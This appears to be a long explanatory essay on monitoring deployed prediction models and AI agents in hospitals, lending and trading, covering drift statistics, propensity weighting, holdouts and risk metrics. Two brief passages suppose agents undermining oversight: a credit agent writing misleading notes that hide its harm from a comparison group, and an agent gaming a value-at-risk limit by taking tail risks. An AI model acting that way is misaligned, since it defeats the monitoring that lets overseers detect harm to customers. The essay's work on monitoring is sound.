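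The hospital gets a complete record of every patient it turns away, whereas a bank has no repayment records for the applicants it rejects. Each death among these patients appears to confirm the prediction, so collecting more records would only make the hospital more confident. Nobody would find out if ECMO machines improved enough for such patients to do well on them.

*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. Suppose the hospital has 100 older records of these patients, with nine survivors, and 100 newer ones, with none. Retraining on both sets equally gives an estimate of 4.5%. Giving the newer records a quarter of the weight raises it to 7.2%, and ignoring them brings it back to 9%. But if ECMO has improved and 15% of these patients would now survive with it, all three estimates are too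 low, and all are below the cutoff. Down-weighting can keep the model's estimates from getting worse, but it can't provide evidence of how these patients would do on ECMO now.

The paper also suggests looking for patients whose doctors either had no access to an AI prediction or gave them ECMO even though the AI predicted a poor outcome. These cases could show that ECMO had improved. But they may be rare, and the doctors may have picked the patients who seemed strongest, which would make ECMO look better than it is.

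### What a drift alarm leaves out

Outcomes take time to arrive, so monitoring teams often watch the inputs instead. Suppose the share of a hospital's emergency patients who are over 75 rises from 30% to 50%. A common statistic for such changes is the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of patients in group i at baseline, and qᵢ is the share now. With two age groups, the index is 0.17. *When Predictions Shape Reality* uses both ageing and triage as examples of how patient data shift. The town's population may have aged (external drift), or the hospital may have introduced a triage model that sends many younger patients to a clinic (self-induced drift). The index is 0.17 either way, because the formula uses only the two sets of shares. A more sensitive test would detect the change sooner but still couldn't identify its cause.

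The hospital needs to know the cause to choose the right response. If the town has aged, recent records are a reasonable guide to future patients, and retraining may help. If the triage model has sent younger patients elsewhere, the hospital should find out how they fared at the clinic. Retraining the model on the patients who remain would leave it with less information about the people it sends away.

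Sometimes the cause of a change is obvious. According to ACP Internist, the first wave of COVID-19 changed the pattern of sepsis alerts so much that one hospital temporarily turned them off. More often, an engineer can only check whether the change began when the hospital introduced the model. This is useful evidence, but van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that before-and-after differences can also reflect general trends and other policy changes made at the same time.

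Input statistics can also miss self-induced drift completely. In the readmission example, the patients' ages, diagnoses and test results could stay the same while the appointments halved readmissions. The PSI would be zero even though the relation between features and outcomes had changed.

Some companies let an alarm start retraining automatically, before an engineer can ask what caused it. Suppose the readmission hospital does this and gives appointments to any group whose predicted risk is at least 30%. The appointments reduce returns to 25%, which sets off the alarm, and the retrained model predicts 25%. Those 200 patients no longer qualify, so 100 of them return the next year instead of 50. That sets off another alarm, and the next model flags them again. With yearly retraining on the latest records, the hospital would withhold useful care every second year because the appointments had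 lowered returns the year before.

The mistake becomes visible when the hospital stops the appointments, but the bank that cut credit limits gets no such correction. Its model is already performatively stable, so retraining after an unrelated alarm, such as one about customers' ages, would return the same prediction. If the bank also resets its baseline to recent records after each retraining, the drift statistic returns to zero, and the bank then measures later changes against a baseline that includes the defaults its own cuts caused.

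## What must a monitor do beyond watching the logs?

A hospital that monitors its readmission model has to decide what it wants to know, because it needs different data to measure whether the model's predictions are right, whether using the model helps, or how many patients come back.

| Question | Answer for the hospital with 1,000 patients | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Are the predictions right? | 50% of flagged patients would return without an appointment | Outcomes without an appointment for every kind of flagged patient |
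| Does using the model help? | It prevents 50 returns | Outcomes for similar patients whose doctors don't have the model |
| How are patients doing? | 130 return, if 10% of unflagged patients do | Ordinary records |

Feng and colleagues distinguish a model's *standalone performance*, meaning the accuracy of its predictions, from its overall effect on patients. A hospital can measure standalone performance by randomising who gets an appointment. To measure the overall effect, it should randomise which patients' doctors see a prediction. Doctors without the model would still book some appointments, so comparing patients with and without appointments would measure the effect of appointments rather than the effect of the model.

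### Weighting patients by their chance of treatment

In an ordinary hospital, doctors decide who gets an appointment. Suppose again that half of the 200 flagged patients have a 60% risk of returning if they don't get an appointment, and the other half have a 40% risk. This time, doctors book appointments for 80 of the 100 sicker patients and 20 of the other 100. Of the 100 flagged patients without an appointment, 44 return, so the model's prediction of 50% looks too high.

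The hospital can correct this if it knows each patient's propensity, which here is the probability of getting or not getting an appointment. *Inverse propensity weighting* divides each patient's outcome by the probability of the action that patient received. Only one in five of the sicker patients got no appointment, so the outcome of each of these patients is divided by 1/5 and counts five times.

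| Flagged patients | Without an appointment | Probability of this | Returns | Weight | Weighted returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 sicker | 20 | 20% | 12 | 5 | 60 |
| 100 others | 80 | 80% | 32 | 1.25 | 40 |

The weighted total is 100 returns among 200 patients, or the correct 50%. If appointments halve the risk, the same method gives 25% for patients who have one, compared with a raw figure of 28%. Appointments therefore lower the risk by 25 percentage points, but the raw figures show a drop of only 16.

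The method depends on *positivity*, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of receiving each action being compared. If doctors booked appointments for all 100 sicker patients, the hospital would have no sicker patients without appointments to weight. Having very few is almost as bad. If doctors booked 98 appointments, each of the two remaining patients would stand for 50, and the hospital's estimate would be 20%, 45% or 70% depending on whether none, one or both returned.

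Weighting also fails if doctors act on something that isn't in the records, such as how frail a patient looks. A hospital can detect problems with positivity from its records, but it can't tell from them whether doctors used unrecorded information. Randomising appointments with known probabilities removes this second problem.

### Control charts that correct for treatment

Feng and colleagues built such corrections into CUSUM charts, which accumulate deviations over time. Suppose the hospital wants an alarm if the model's precision without appointments falls below 48%. For each flagged patient, the chart adds 0.48 if the patient stays out of hospital and subtracts 0.52 if the patient returns. Each day, it adds up these scores from every possible start day to the present and plots the largest total.

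While the true rate is 50%, the total falls by an average of 0.02 per patient. If the rate drops to 38%, the total rises by an average of 0.10 per patient and eventually crosses the limit. A chart that ignores the appointments would use the observed rate of 25%, so its total would rise by an average of 0.23 per patient from the day the hospital began using the model, even though the predictions were right.

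In the simulation, the model predicts each patient's risk twice, once with a follow-up appointment and once without. Feng and colleagues compared three criteria for an acceptable model. The most familiar requires precision and *negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged patients who don't return, to stay above fixed thresholds on average. A stricter one applies thresholds to each subgroup on a list. The strictest requires that predictions not be overconfident for any kind of patient. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, an 80% prediction fails if the true risk is 70%, but not if it is 90%, because then the prediction was too cautious.

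They tested each of three criteria on data in which doctors chose the treatment and on data in which treatment was random, for a total of six procedures. A seventh procedure, a naive chart, tracked average performance without correction.

| Criterion | When doctors choose | When treatment is random |
|---|---|---|
| Average performance | Needs positivity, complete records of doctors' reasons, and a preliminary study of whom they treat | Needs positivity, which the design can ensure |
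| Performance in each subgroup | As above, but can give less weight to subgroups in which nearly everyone gets the same treatment | Needs positivity and a threshold for each subgroup |
| No overconfidence | Needs complete records of doctors' reasons | Needs neither |

The overconfidence chart needs no weights because it compares each patient's outcome with the prediction for the treatment that patient received. It still works if some kinds of patient rarely get an appointment, but it then provides little information about them. However, its alarms are harder to interpret, and one may go off because the model was badly calibrated from the start.

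Feng and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 simulated patients and then left it unchanged. New patients arrived one at a time, and at time 500 the true risks shifted. The researchers varied which patients the shift affected (those with or without an appointment), how widely it applied (to everyone, to a subgroup on the monitor's list, or to a subgroup that didn't match the list), and how far the risk moved (10 or 20 points). They set each chart's limits so that it would have at most a 10% chance of any false alarm over 4,000 time points.

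The naive chart's speed was erratic across these twelve settings. It was the fastest to detect the shift when everyone was affected, though partly because precision had already dropped when doctors began to use the model. In other settings it was among the slowest. Among the corrected charts, those that tracked overconfidence were consistently the most likely to detect the shift, and their lead tended to be larger when the shift was smaller or affected fewer patients. Neither monitoring average performance nor monitoring subgroup performance was always better.

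Randomising treatment helped only in some settings. When doctors chose who got an appointment, most patients had none, so randomising moved some of them into the appointment group. This made detecting changes faster among patients with appointments and slower among the rest. It made little difference to the overconfidence charts. Feng and colleagues conclude that a hospital like this one could reasonably monitor overconfidence without randomising anyone, though it might first have to recalibrate its model.

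That conclusion rests on assumptions that were built into the simulation. The simulated doctors had no hidden reasons for their choices, and the charts that use treatment probabilities were given accurate values. Real hospitals also face biases that these charts don't correct. For example, doctors may consult the model only for difficult cases, or an insurer may pay for follow-up based on the predicted risk.

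### Why better models are harder to check

Positivity becomes harder to satisfy as a model improves or as people follow it more closely. The formula Feng and colleagues used for treatment choices shows why. The log-odds of an appointment equal k times the predicted reduction in risk, where k is 6 for doctors who follow the model closely and 2 for the randomised data.

| Predicted reduction in risk | Chance of an appointment, k = 2 | Chance of an appointment, k = 6 | Weight of a patient without one, k = 2 | Weight of a patient without one, k = 6 |
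|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 55% | 65% | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 50 points | 73% | 95% | 3.7 | 21 |

A model that better identifies the patients who benefit will predict large reductions for more of them, and few of those patients will go without an appointment. In the extreme case, an agent always takes the action it rates highest, so every propensity is 0 or 1 and no amount of data will show what the other action would have done.

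### Recording probabilities and adding chance

An operator can therefore have an agent record the action it took and the probability of each action it could have taken. This takes little extra work if the agent already chooses with some randomness. If it doesn't, the operator has to add some, for instance by having a credit agent occasionally offer a slightly higher or lower limit. How much randomness is ethical depends on what the other action could do to someone. A credit limit of $1,200 instead of $1,000 would harm few customers, but randomly withholding a treatment that works could harm patients.

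Language-model agents make this harder because many different replies can lead to the same action, so the probability of one reply isn't the probability of the action. An operator could estimate each action's probability by running the agent many times on the same case, without carrying out the actions, and counting how often it chooses each one.

With these records, a bank can estimate how a new policy would perform before deploying it. Statisticians call this *off-policy evaluation*. If the old agent gave a group of customers a high limit 20% of the time and the new one would do so 60% of the time, the bank counts each record of a high limit in that group three times. The method fails for actions the old agent never took, and it assumes that customers will respond to each limit as they did before. For example, the bank couldn't have learned from these records that customers would stop answering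 its calls once it phoned everyone.

Chance also offers a direct test of whether decisions affect outcomes at all. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose assigning predictions by coin flip before anyone deploys a model, acting on them, and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. If the outcome occurs at rates p₀ and p₁ in the two groups, they estimate that each group needs

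N = 3.841 × [2(p₀ + p₁) − (p₀ + p₁)²] / [2(p₀ − p₁)²]

cases for a test at the usual 5% level. To tell a readmission rate of 25% from one of 50%, the hospital would need 29 patients in each group. To tell a default rate of 4% from 6%, a bank would need about 900 customers in each, and to tell 4% from 4.5%, about 12,500. Even these numbers are optimistic. The formula sets the expected result equal to the threshold for detection, so a test of this size would find a real effect only about half the time. Roughly twice as many cases would raise the chance to 80%.

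Gower-Winter and Krempl tried the method on records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had randomly placed some recommended items on the left, centre or right of the page. They treated placement as the prediction and a click as the outcome. In the full data, the method detected an effect of placement on clicks for men but not for women. The effect for men was tiny, and the method detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records.

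They suggest that deploying a model may be inappropriate when its effects are too subtle to detect and experiments are costly or unethical, unless another method can find the effects. This seems too strong when a small effect would also do little harm. But their test compares averages, so, as they acknowledge, it can miss effects that differ between groups. A policy that raised defaults among younger customers and lowered them among older ones could go undetected. The method also does not yet handle outcomes that arrive late or contain errors. For systems already in use, *When Predictions Shape Reality* lists a detector called CB-PDD, which aims to tell whether a change in a data stream came from the model or from outside.

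### Random approvals in lending

A bank can learn about the applicants it usually rejects by approving a few of them at random. In the earlier example, the bank rejected 400 of 1,000 applicants, and the overall default rate could have been anywhere from 3% to 43%. Suppose it approves 40 of the 400 at random and 12 of them default. Its best estimate of the overall rate is then 15%, with a likely range of roughly 10% to 21%. This leaves the bank with 12 bad loans and 12 people with debts they can't repay. Small loans limit both harms, but they may not show how people would handle larger ones.

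Few lenders have published such data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,967 randomly approved micro-loans from Monedo, which lent to customers in Spain. Of these, 66% defaulted, meaning that the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved normally. Selection can't explain the whole gap. Monedo had accepted about 69% of its other applicants, so even if it had accepted the rest and they had all defaulted, the overall rate would have been only 58%. The random sample probably also differed in some other way, such as when people applied.

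Kozodoi and colleagues used the random loans to check methods that banks use when they have no such loans. Estimating a credit model's AUC from accepted customers alone gave an average error of 0.12. Reweighting those customers to resemble all applicants did not help, giving an error of 0.13. On two other measures, a doubly robust method, which combines weights with predicted outcomes, did worse than ignoring the rejected applicants. This is the positivity problem again, because reweighting can't supply records of people whom a lender always turns away.

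The paper's Bayesian method reduced the error to 0.01. It repeatedly fills in the missing outcomes based on an existing estimate of each applicant's risk, then averages the results. The method is worth testing elsewhere, but it relies on that existing estimate, and the evidence comes from one lender.

Random approval of every kind of applicant may be too expensive for many banks. *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025) studies lenders that explore, meaning they sometimes go against their current rule, but limit the cost. Its model implies that a lender that never explores can set its threshold too high and so approve too few people from minority groups. A bank that explores only among applicants just below its threshold loses less money but learns nothing about those further down.

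### Holdout groups

In medicine, a *holdout* is a group of patients whose doctors don't receive the model's predictions. These patients can still get any treatment, and engineers retrain the model only on the holdout's records. Engineers can't substitute patients whose doctors saw a prediction and decided not to act, because the doctors' decisions determined who is in that group.

Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, worked out how large a holdout set should be. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. If the holdout set is too small, the next version of the score will be inaccurate for everyone, but women in the set go without the benefit of the current version, so the set should be no larger than necessary.

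For a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score refitted every five years, the best group size was about 10,300 of the 400,000 pregnancies between refits, or under 3%. Another estimation method gave 13,300 and almost the same expected number of cases, so the exact size matters little. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise choosing a larger group when in doubt, because harm can rise faster when the group is too small than when it is too large. They had to use published figures and synthetic data, so these numbers illustrate the method and are not a recommendation for real clinics.

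Small organisations need to hold out a much larger share of their population. Under a common assumption about how models improve with data, the best holdout size grows with the square root of the population. If that held here, a hospital group with a hundredth of the pregnancies would need a holdout a tenth the size, or about a quarter of its patients.

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, discuss whether hospitals may withhold a score from some patients. A doctor who has a useful score ought to use it for their patient. But if every doctor does so and engineers retrain on the results, the score gets worse for all later patients. A random holdout gives the most representative data, but the patients in it don't consent. Holding out whole hospitals gives all patients in one place the same standard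 of care, but that standard then depends on where they live. Volunteers consent, but they tend to differ from other patients, so a model trained on them may serve under-represented groups badly.

Chislett and colleagues argue that holdouts are generally necessary because hospitals rarely record how a score influenced treatment. They accept that a holdout may be unjustifiable, even with volunteers, if going without the score could seriously harm patients. Aslett and Liley worked on both this paper and the one on pre-eclampsia, so the papers are not independent endorsements of holdouts.

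### Keeping an earlier policy for comparison

A company can also keep the last approved version of its agent running on a random share of its cases. This would help the bank that couldn't tell why its default rate had risen from 4% to 6%. The new agent probably caused the rise if customers under last year's agent still default at 4%, but probably didn't if they now default at 6% too. By the formula above, the bank would need about 900 customers in each group for an even chance of detecting that difference.

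The comparison measures only the difference between last year's agent and the new one. Last year's agent also affects its customers, so a problem common to both versions won't show up in the comparison. To find it, the bank would need a third group of customers whose limits are set by a simpler rule, such as the same limit for everyone with a given income.

Freezing an agent completely, including its memory and tools, can be difficult when a supplier withdraws an old language model. The customers in the frozen group also miss any improvements. The bank should end the comparison if it learns that the old version is harming them. It may eventually have to replace the old version anyway, because the world has changed too much for that version to be a useful baseline.

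### When the groups affect each other

All these comparisons assume that what happens in one group doesn't affect the other. Suppose the new credit agent writes misleading notes in a customer database, and the frozen agent reads them. Both agents then lower limits, and both groups default more. The difference in default rates stays at zero, so the bank concludes that the new agent is harmless. The same can happen when customers in the two groups talk to each other or compete in the same market.

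Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, study a version of this problem in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two algorithms. If both algorithms retrain on all users' data, each benefits from what the other has tried. In the worst case they simulated, an ordinary A/B test exaggerated how often users took up recommendations nearly tenfold.

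Brennan and colleagues also found signs of the problem in a large commercial recommender, where an experiment promoted newly published items in a quarter of countries. Users in the other countries also began to watch or read more new items, especially where their tastes overlapped with those in the treated countries. This fits the idea that the shared system had learned from treated users' data which new items were good. But it is a correlation among countries, and they do not treat it as proof.

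A company can reduce this bias in several ways:

| Design | What the company separates | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster randomisation | Groups of similar users, such as countries | Less precise, and similar users remain in different groups |
| Data diversion | The training data of each algorithm | Each algorithm has less data and may perform worse |
| User and item diversion | The data and the items that each group can see | Each algorithm also has fewer items to recommend |

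In one set of simulations, separating both users and items removed the most bias, and clustering removed the least. But the other designs sometimes left an algorithm with too little data, which created a bias in the opposite direction, and clustering did not. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that full separation is often infeasible.

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) keeps the pooled data but weights each record by how likely it was to arise under either algorithm. Brennan and colleagues object that these probabilities may be hard to estimate. An agent that logs the probability with which it chose each action would make them easier to estimate.

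For agents with a memory, the equivalent of data diversion is to give each version its own memory store. This stops the versions from passing notes to each other directly, but not through a customer's file that both have to use. In that case, a bank could randomise by branch or region, provided that customers in different places have little to do with each other.

### The monitor's own effects

People who respond to a monitor also change the data, so a company should log their interventions as actions. Suppose the credit agent gives a certain kind of customer a high limit 10% of the time, and loan officers raise 20% of its low limits to the high one. The true probability of a high limit is then 28%. An analyst who used the agent's own figure would give each customer with a high limit a weight of 10 instead of 3.6, almost three times the correct weight.

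A useful log would record the agent's proposal and its probability, the final action, and who made any change and why. The reason matters because officers may know things the agent doesn't. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of a lender that manually rejects applicants with a court judgment against them. If that judgment isn't in the data, weighting by the recorded features won't correct the resulting bias.

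Alarms can change people's behaviour even when nobody changes the model. Feng and colleagues allow for this by letting doctors' choices depend on the model's recent performance. If doctors respond to an alarm by ignoring half of the flags, the model's observed precision rises, and a chart that still uses the old propensities becomes wrong. Feng and colleagues therefore recommend that charts using weights from doctors' past choices be paired with a second chart to detect changes in whom doctors treat.

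The bank can apply the same methods to its own responses. When an alarm leads it to freeze credit limits for customers under 25, it could exempt a random fifth of them and compare the groups in June. It shouldn't do this if the alarm points to serious harm. Retraining is also an action, so the log should record which version of the model, and of any memory, produced each decision. Otherwise engineers can't tell which records a given version influenced, or leave them out of the next training set.

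### Are total outcomes enough?

A hospital manager might argue that counting readmissions, and acting when they rise, is enough, because the hospital exists to keep patients well. This count would include the patients the model leaves out, and a similar count of deaths would have revealed the extra deaths in the radiotherapy example while the model's AUC was improving.

But a count without a comparison can't show what the model contributed. The hospital in the earlier example has 130 returns per 1,000 patients both in the first year, when its appointments help, and two years later, when the patients are healthier and the appointments do nothing. A random holdout would distinguish the two years, because it would have 180 returns per 1,000 patients in the first year and 130 two years later.

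Even then, the hospital would know that the model had stopped helping, but not whether to retrain it, lengthen the appointments or ask why doctors ignore the flags. To decide, it would need the model's standalone accuracy, the effect of an appointment and a record of who got one. The comparison is also slow. It would take about 400 patients in each group to have an even chance of detecting a difference between 18% and 13%, and a hospital with 1,000 patients a year might be unwilling to hold out so many.

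## How can an agent's decisions be tied to measures of risk?

A bank's managers usually want to know how much money an agent could lose, and they can't work this out from its accuracy or a count of defaults. A *risk metric* is a number that summarises possible harm or loss. To tie one to an agent's decisions, the bank has to work out how each decision changes its exposure, the amount the bank stands to lose. It then estimates how likely losses of different sizes now are, and reduces that distribution to a single number.

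Banks commonly estimate the expected loss on a customer by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the debt they would fail to recover, and the amount owed at default. Suppose an agent raises a customer's credit limit from $1,000 to $2,000, and the customer borrows the full amount both before and after the change. At the old limit, the customer had a 4% chance of default and the bank would have lost 80% of the debt, so the expected loss was $32. Doubling the debt alone would raise this to $64. But if the larger debt also raises the chance of default to 5%, the expected loss is $80. The agent's decision then added $48 to the expected loss, and a bank that kept using the old default probability would miss $16 of that increase.

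### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Expected loss is an average, so it gives little warning of a very bad year. Banks therefore simulate many possible years and look at the worst ones. *Value at risk* at the 95% level is the smallest amount that losses stay within at least 95% of the time:

VaR₉₅(L) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) ≥ 0.95

*Expected shortfall* at the same level, which some authors call conditional value at risk, is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The two can give very different pictures of the same agent. Suppose a bank simulates 100 equally likely years under an old agent and a new one:

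| | Sixth-worst year | Five worst years | 95% value at risk | 95% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | $3.5m | $4m, $5m, $6m, $7m, $8m | $3.5m | $6m |
| New agent | $3.5m | $4m, $5m, $6m, $7m, $28m | $3.5m | $10m |

Value at risk doesn't measure how bad the worst five years are, so it doesn't show the difference. An agent that learns to maximise profit while keeping value at risk under a limit has an incentive to take risks of this kind. Expected shortfall would show the difference, but only if the bank's simulation includes the $28 million year.

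### How much of a loss did the agent cause?

A bank can measure how much an agent has added to the bank's losses by randomly assigning applicants to the live policy or a frozen one. Suppose each policy builds a loan book of $100 million, and a year later the live book has lost 2.6% and the frozen book 2.0%. A recession would have hit both books, so the bank can attribute the $0.6 million difference to the change in policy, before allowing for sampling error.

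That error depends on the number of loans. If each book has 10,000 loans of $10,000, every default loses the whole loan, and borrowers default independently, then 260 loans defaulted in one book and 200 in the other. The 95% confidence interval for the extra loss runs from about $0.2 million to $1.0 million. If each book instead has 1,000 loans of $100,000, the interval runs from a saving of $0.7 million to an extra loss of $1.9 million, so the bank couldn't tell whether the live policy was worse.

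A good decision log can help narrow the cause of the extra losses. The bank can run each policy on the other book's applications, without acting on the results, and record where the policies disagree. If they agree on nine applicants in ten, the extra losses should come from the remaining tenth, apart from chance. The engineers can then check whether, in that tenth, the live policy approved riskier people or gave the same people larger loans.

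This comparison measures the difference in one year's losses, but not in value at risk or expected shortfall, which depend mostly on outcomes that didn't occur that year. For example, a new policy might lose less than the frozen one in a good year (1.5% against 2%) but more in a recession (9% against 5%). To compare tail risk, the bank has to put both loan books through the same simulated recessions. The results then depend on how it assumes borrowers would respond, and it may have no records of borrowers in a recession under the new policy.

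### When an agent's trades move prices

Trading agents add a further problem because their decisions can change the price of everything they hold. Firms often estimate value at risk from past price changes, which assumes that the agent's decisions don't affect prices. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2003) distinguishes between exogenous risk, which comes from shocks outside the financial system, and endogenous risk, which people in the market create or amplify by reacting to events and to each other.

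A simple example shows why past data can be a poor guide. Suppose an agent sells 5% of its original holding for every 1% fall in the price, and each $1 million of sales lowers the price by another 0.1%. If outside news lowers the price by s, the total fall is

total fall = s / (1 − f)

where f is the further fall that the agent's selling causes for each 1% fall. It has the same role as e in the lender example, and the loop again runs away when it reaches 1.

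| Agent's holding | f | Total fall after news that lowers the price by 2% |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.05 | 2.1% |
| $100 million | 0.5 | 4% |
| $200 million | 1 | Continues until the agent has sold everything or others buy |

Suppose news this bad arrives about one day in twenty. While the agent holds $10 million, the firm estimates its value at risk at 2.1% of the holding. The agent does well and its holding grows to $100 million, so the firm now expects to lose $2.1 million on such a day. But the price would fall by 4%, and the loss would be nearly twice as large. More years of data wouldn't correct the estimate if they came from when the agent's holding was small.

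The firm's response to the metric can make a fall in price worse. After a day of losses, the firm re-estimates value at risk, finds that the agent is over its limit, and orders the agent to sell. Those sales lower the price again, which raises the next estimate.

### Four proposals for linking decisions to risk

Four proposals from 2026 deal with different parts of the link between decisions and risk. *Scalable Runtime Governance for Agentic AI in Financial Services* (Szpruch, Sudjianto and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the log, which records each run of an agent as a sequence of states and actions, (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T). A state contains facts that matter for control, such as whether a person has approved the work. Each log entry also includes the agent's permissions and the result of every check.

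One approach is to divide an agent's work into *capabilities*, each a limited set of actions with its own permissions, constraints and required evidence. A bank can test a capability once and reuse much of the evidence elsewhere. The bank then assigns each use of an agent to one of four risk tiers, ranging from drafting text to taking irreversible actions. The tier depends mainly on what the agent may do and how much harm a failure could cause.

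In one example, an agent drafts a memo on a company that wants to borrow. The agent counts some earnings twice, so it reports a coverage ratio (earnings relative to debt costs) of 2.82 instead of 1.82. The figure looks plausible, so a second language model might accept it. In the proposed system, an ordinary calculator recomputes the ratio, and the work stops if the two figures don't match. The agent can't release the memo until the log contains a verified human approval.

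If the bank made the loan anyway and the company defaulted, staff could trace the decision through this log. They still couldn't tell how much the error had added to the bank's losses, because the proposal does not calculate a loss distribution. Its controller also chooses each step by fixed rules, so the log can't show what another action would have led to.

Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, look for changes in how an agent's decisions respond to costs. They calculate *regret*, the loss from acting on an expected cost instead of the actual one. Let c be the cost, μ its average and π(c) the agent's decision. Let c_u = μ + u(c − μ), so that the cost doesn't vary when u is 0 and varies fully when u is 1. Then:

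Regret = −∫₀¹ [Cov(c_u, π(c_u)) / u] du, which is at most −Cov(c, π(c))

Covariance measures how two quantities move together. It is negative for an agent that trades less when costs are high, so the minus sign makes regret positive. If the decision is a straight-line function of the cost, regret is exactly half the upper bound.

For example, suppose the cost of trading is equally likely to be 1 above or 1 below its average, and the agent trades 0.2 less for each unit of extra cost. The covariance is −0.2 and regret is 0.1. If the agent starts trading 1.2 less for each unit, regret rises to 0.6. The increase means that costs now have a much larger effect on what the agent does. Despite the name, higher regret doesn't mean that the firm is losing more money, and its profits may even have improved.

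Aldridge and Krawciw simulated this change over 500 periods, with a limit on the size of the agent's position. The change came at period 300 and stayed within the limit. A monitor that used only logged costs and decisions took 55 periods to raise an alarm, while one that could rerun the decision rule at different costs took seven. Across many simulated runs, the log-only monitor was roughly three times slower.

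The researchers also simulated a fraud detector that became unfair to one group of customers after retraining. The share of legitimate payments it declined rose from 11% to 25% for that group and fell to 5% for everyone else. The overall decline rate, fraud losses and total regret all stayed below their alarm limits. But the ratio of regret to its upper bound triggered an alarm after 13 batches of 1,000 transactions, because it falls when errors become systematic. When the researchers made the bias weaker, the method missed about one in six changes.

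The identity is exact only if the agent minimises an objective that is linear in the cost and otherwise fixed. It also assumes that the agent's trades don't affect the cost, which is a weakness when trades move prices. Suppose each unit of trading raises the cost by half a unit. When the cost starts 1 above average, the more reactive agent trades 1.2 less, which lowers the cost to 0.4 above average. The covariance in the log is then −0.48, and the regret estimated from the log alone is 0.24 instead of 0.6, so the estimate misses more than half of the regret because the agent's trades moved the cost.

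Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt the expected-loss formula for loans to agents:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × reach

Suppose an agent that sends payment notices makes a harmful mistake in one task in 10,000, and each mistake affects 200 customers at a cost of $500 per customer. The expected harm is $10 per task. Limiting each task to 20 customers would reduce it to $1, even if the agent were no more reliable. But multiplying averages can mislead. If half of the tasks reach 20 customers, half reach 380, and every mistake occurs in the larger ones, the expected harm is $19 per task, although the average task still reaches 200 customers.

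A failure's reach is hard to estimate when agents use each other's output. Narayanan and Nagaraj suggest mapping these dependencies and counting every agent downstream of the failure. In their simulation of 17 agents, a single failure blocked six others. Their map would not include an agent that affects others only through market prices, unless someone added that link.

Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, starts from expected shortfall and adjusts it for uncertainty. A language model reads market evidence and gives a probability to each of four conditions: risk-on (when investors are willing to take risks), neutral, risk-off and crisis. A Bayesian filter combines these probabilities with earlier beliefs to produce the current belief, bₜ. The measure is:

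BaRₜ = H(bₜ) × (1 + D(bₜ ‖ bₜ₋₁)) × ESₜ

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that runs from 0, when the system is certain, to 1, when all four conditions are equally likely. D is the KL divergence between today's belief and yesterday's, which is larger the more the two differ. ESₜ is the 95% expected shortfall over the last 60 trading days.

Suppose expected shortfall is 1.5% of the portfolio on two successive days:

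| Day | Risk-on | Neutral | Risk-off | Crisis | H | D | Belief at Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10% | 75% | 10% | 5% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.9% |
| Tuesday | 5% | 40% | 30% | 25% | 0.88 | 0.45 | 1.9% |

Belief at Risk doubles before any new losses appear, so it could be a useful early warning. But if the system becomes certain, H is zero and so is Belief at Risk, however large the expected shortfall. Dixon acknowledges that a confident but wrong agent can be dangerous, yet the formula would give such an agent a very low score. This is a serious weakness for agents whose actions make their own predictions come true, because the resulting data may make them more confident.

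Dixon also estimates a control's effectiveness by comparing the number of incidents before and after its introduction. A fall from 100 incidents to 20 counts as an 80% reduction in risk. But if the control prevents 80 incidents costing $1,000 each and misses 20 costing $100,000 each, it reduces losses by only about 4%. The fall may also have other causes.

| Proposal | What it logs | What it computes | Main assumption | Evidence |
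|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szpruch and colleagues | States, actions, permissions, checks and approvals | Risk tiers and whether each step may proceed | The bank can turn its policies into exact rules and log every important step | Worked examples |
| Aldridge and Krawciw | Costs and decisions | Regret and its upper bound | The agent minimises a fixed objective that is linear in the cost | Synthetic trading and fraud data |
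| Nagaraj and Lee | Would need records of harmful actions, their severity and their reach | Expected harm, and tail losses across many agents | The bank can estimate all three factors | Mathematical models with illustrative numbers |
| Dixon | Beliefs, actions and losses | Entropy, change in beliefs, expected shortfall and their product | Four market conditions are enough, and trades don't move prices | Historical US share prices |

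None of the four papers reports a test of its method on a deployed agent. *Model Risk Management for Agentic AI*, an interactive companion to Szpruch and colleagues' paper, is a teaching demonstration. Aldridge and Krawciw discuss three real cases, including an airline that had to compensate a customer for its chatbot's mistake, but they didn't run their monitor on any of them.

Dixon's test comes closest because it uses real prices, from 2021 to 2025. Belief at Risk was highest between March and June 2025, when tariffs and then the conflict between Israel and Iran unsettled markets. But the simulated agent's return is its position multiplied by the market's return, so its trades can't affect prices. The language model may also have learned from its training data how some of these events turned out.

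### When many agents react to the same data

In the price example, a single agent held $100 million. Now suppose ten firms each have an agent that holds $10 million and follows the same selling rule. Each firm measures its own agent's effect on the price and finds that f is 0.05. It therefore expects news that lowers the price by 2% to cause a total fall of 2.1%. But all ten agents sell together, so f for the group is 0.5, and the price falls by 4%. Each firm underestimates its loss by almost half, even though it measured its own agent's effect correctly.

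A frozen policy inside one of these firms wouldn't reveal the problem, because the live and frozen agents trade at the same prices.

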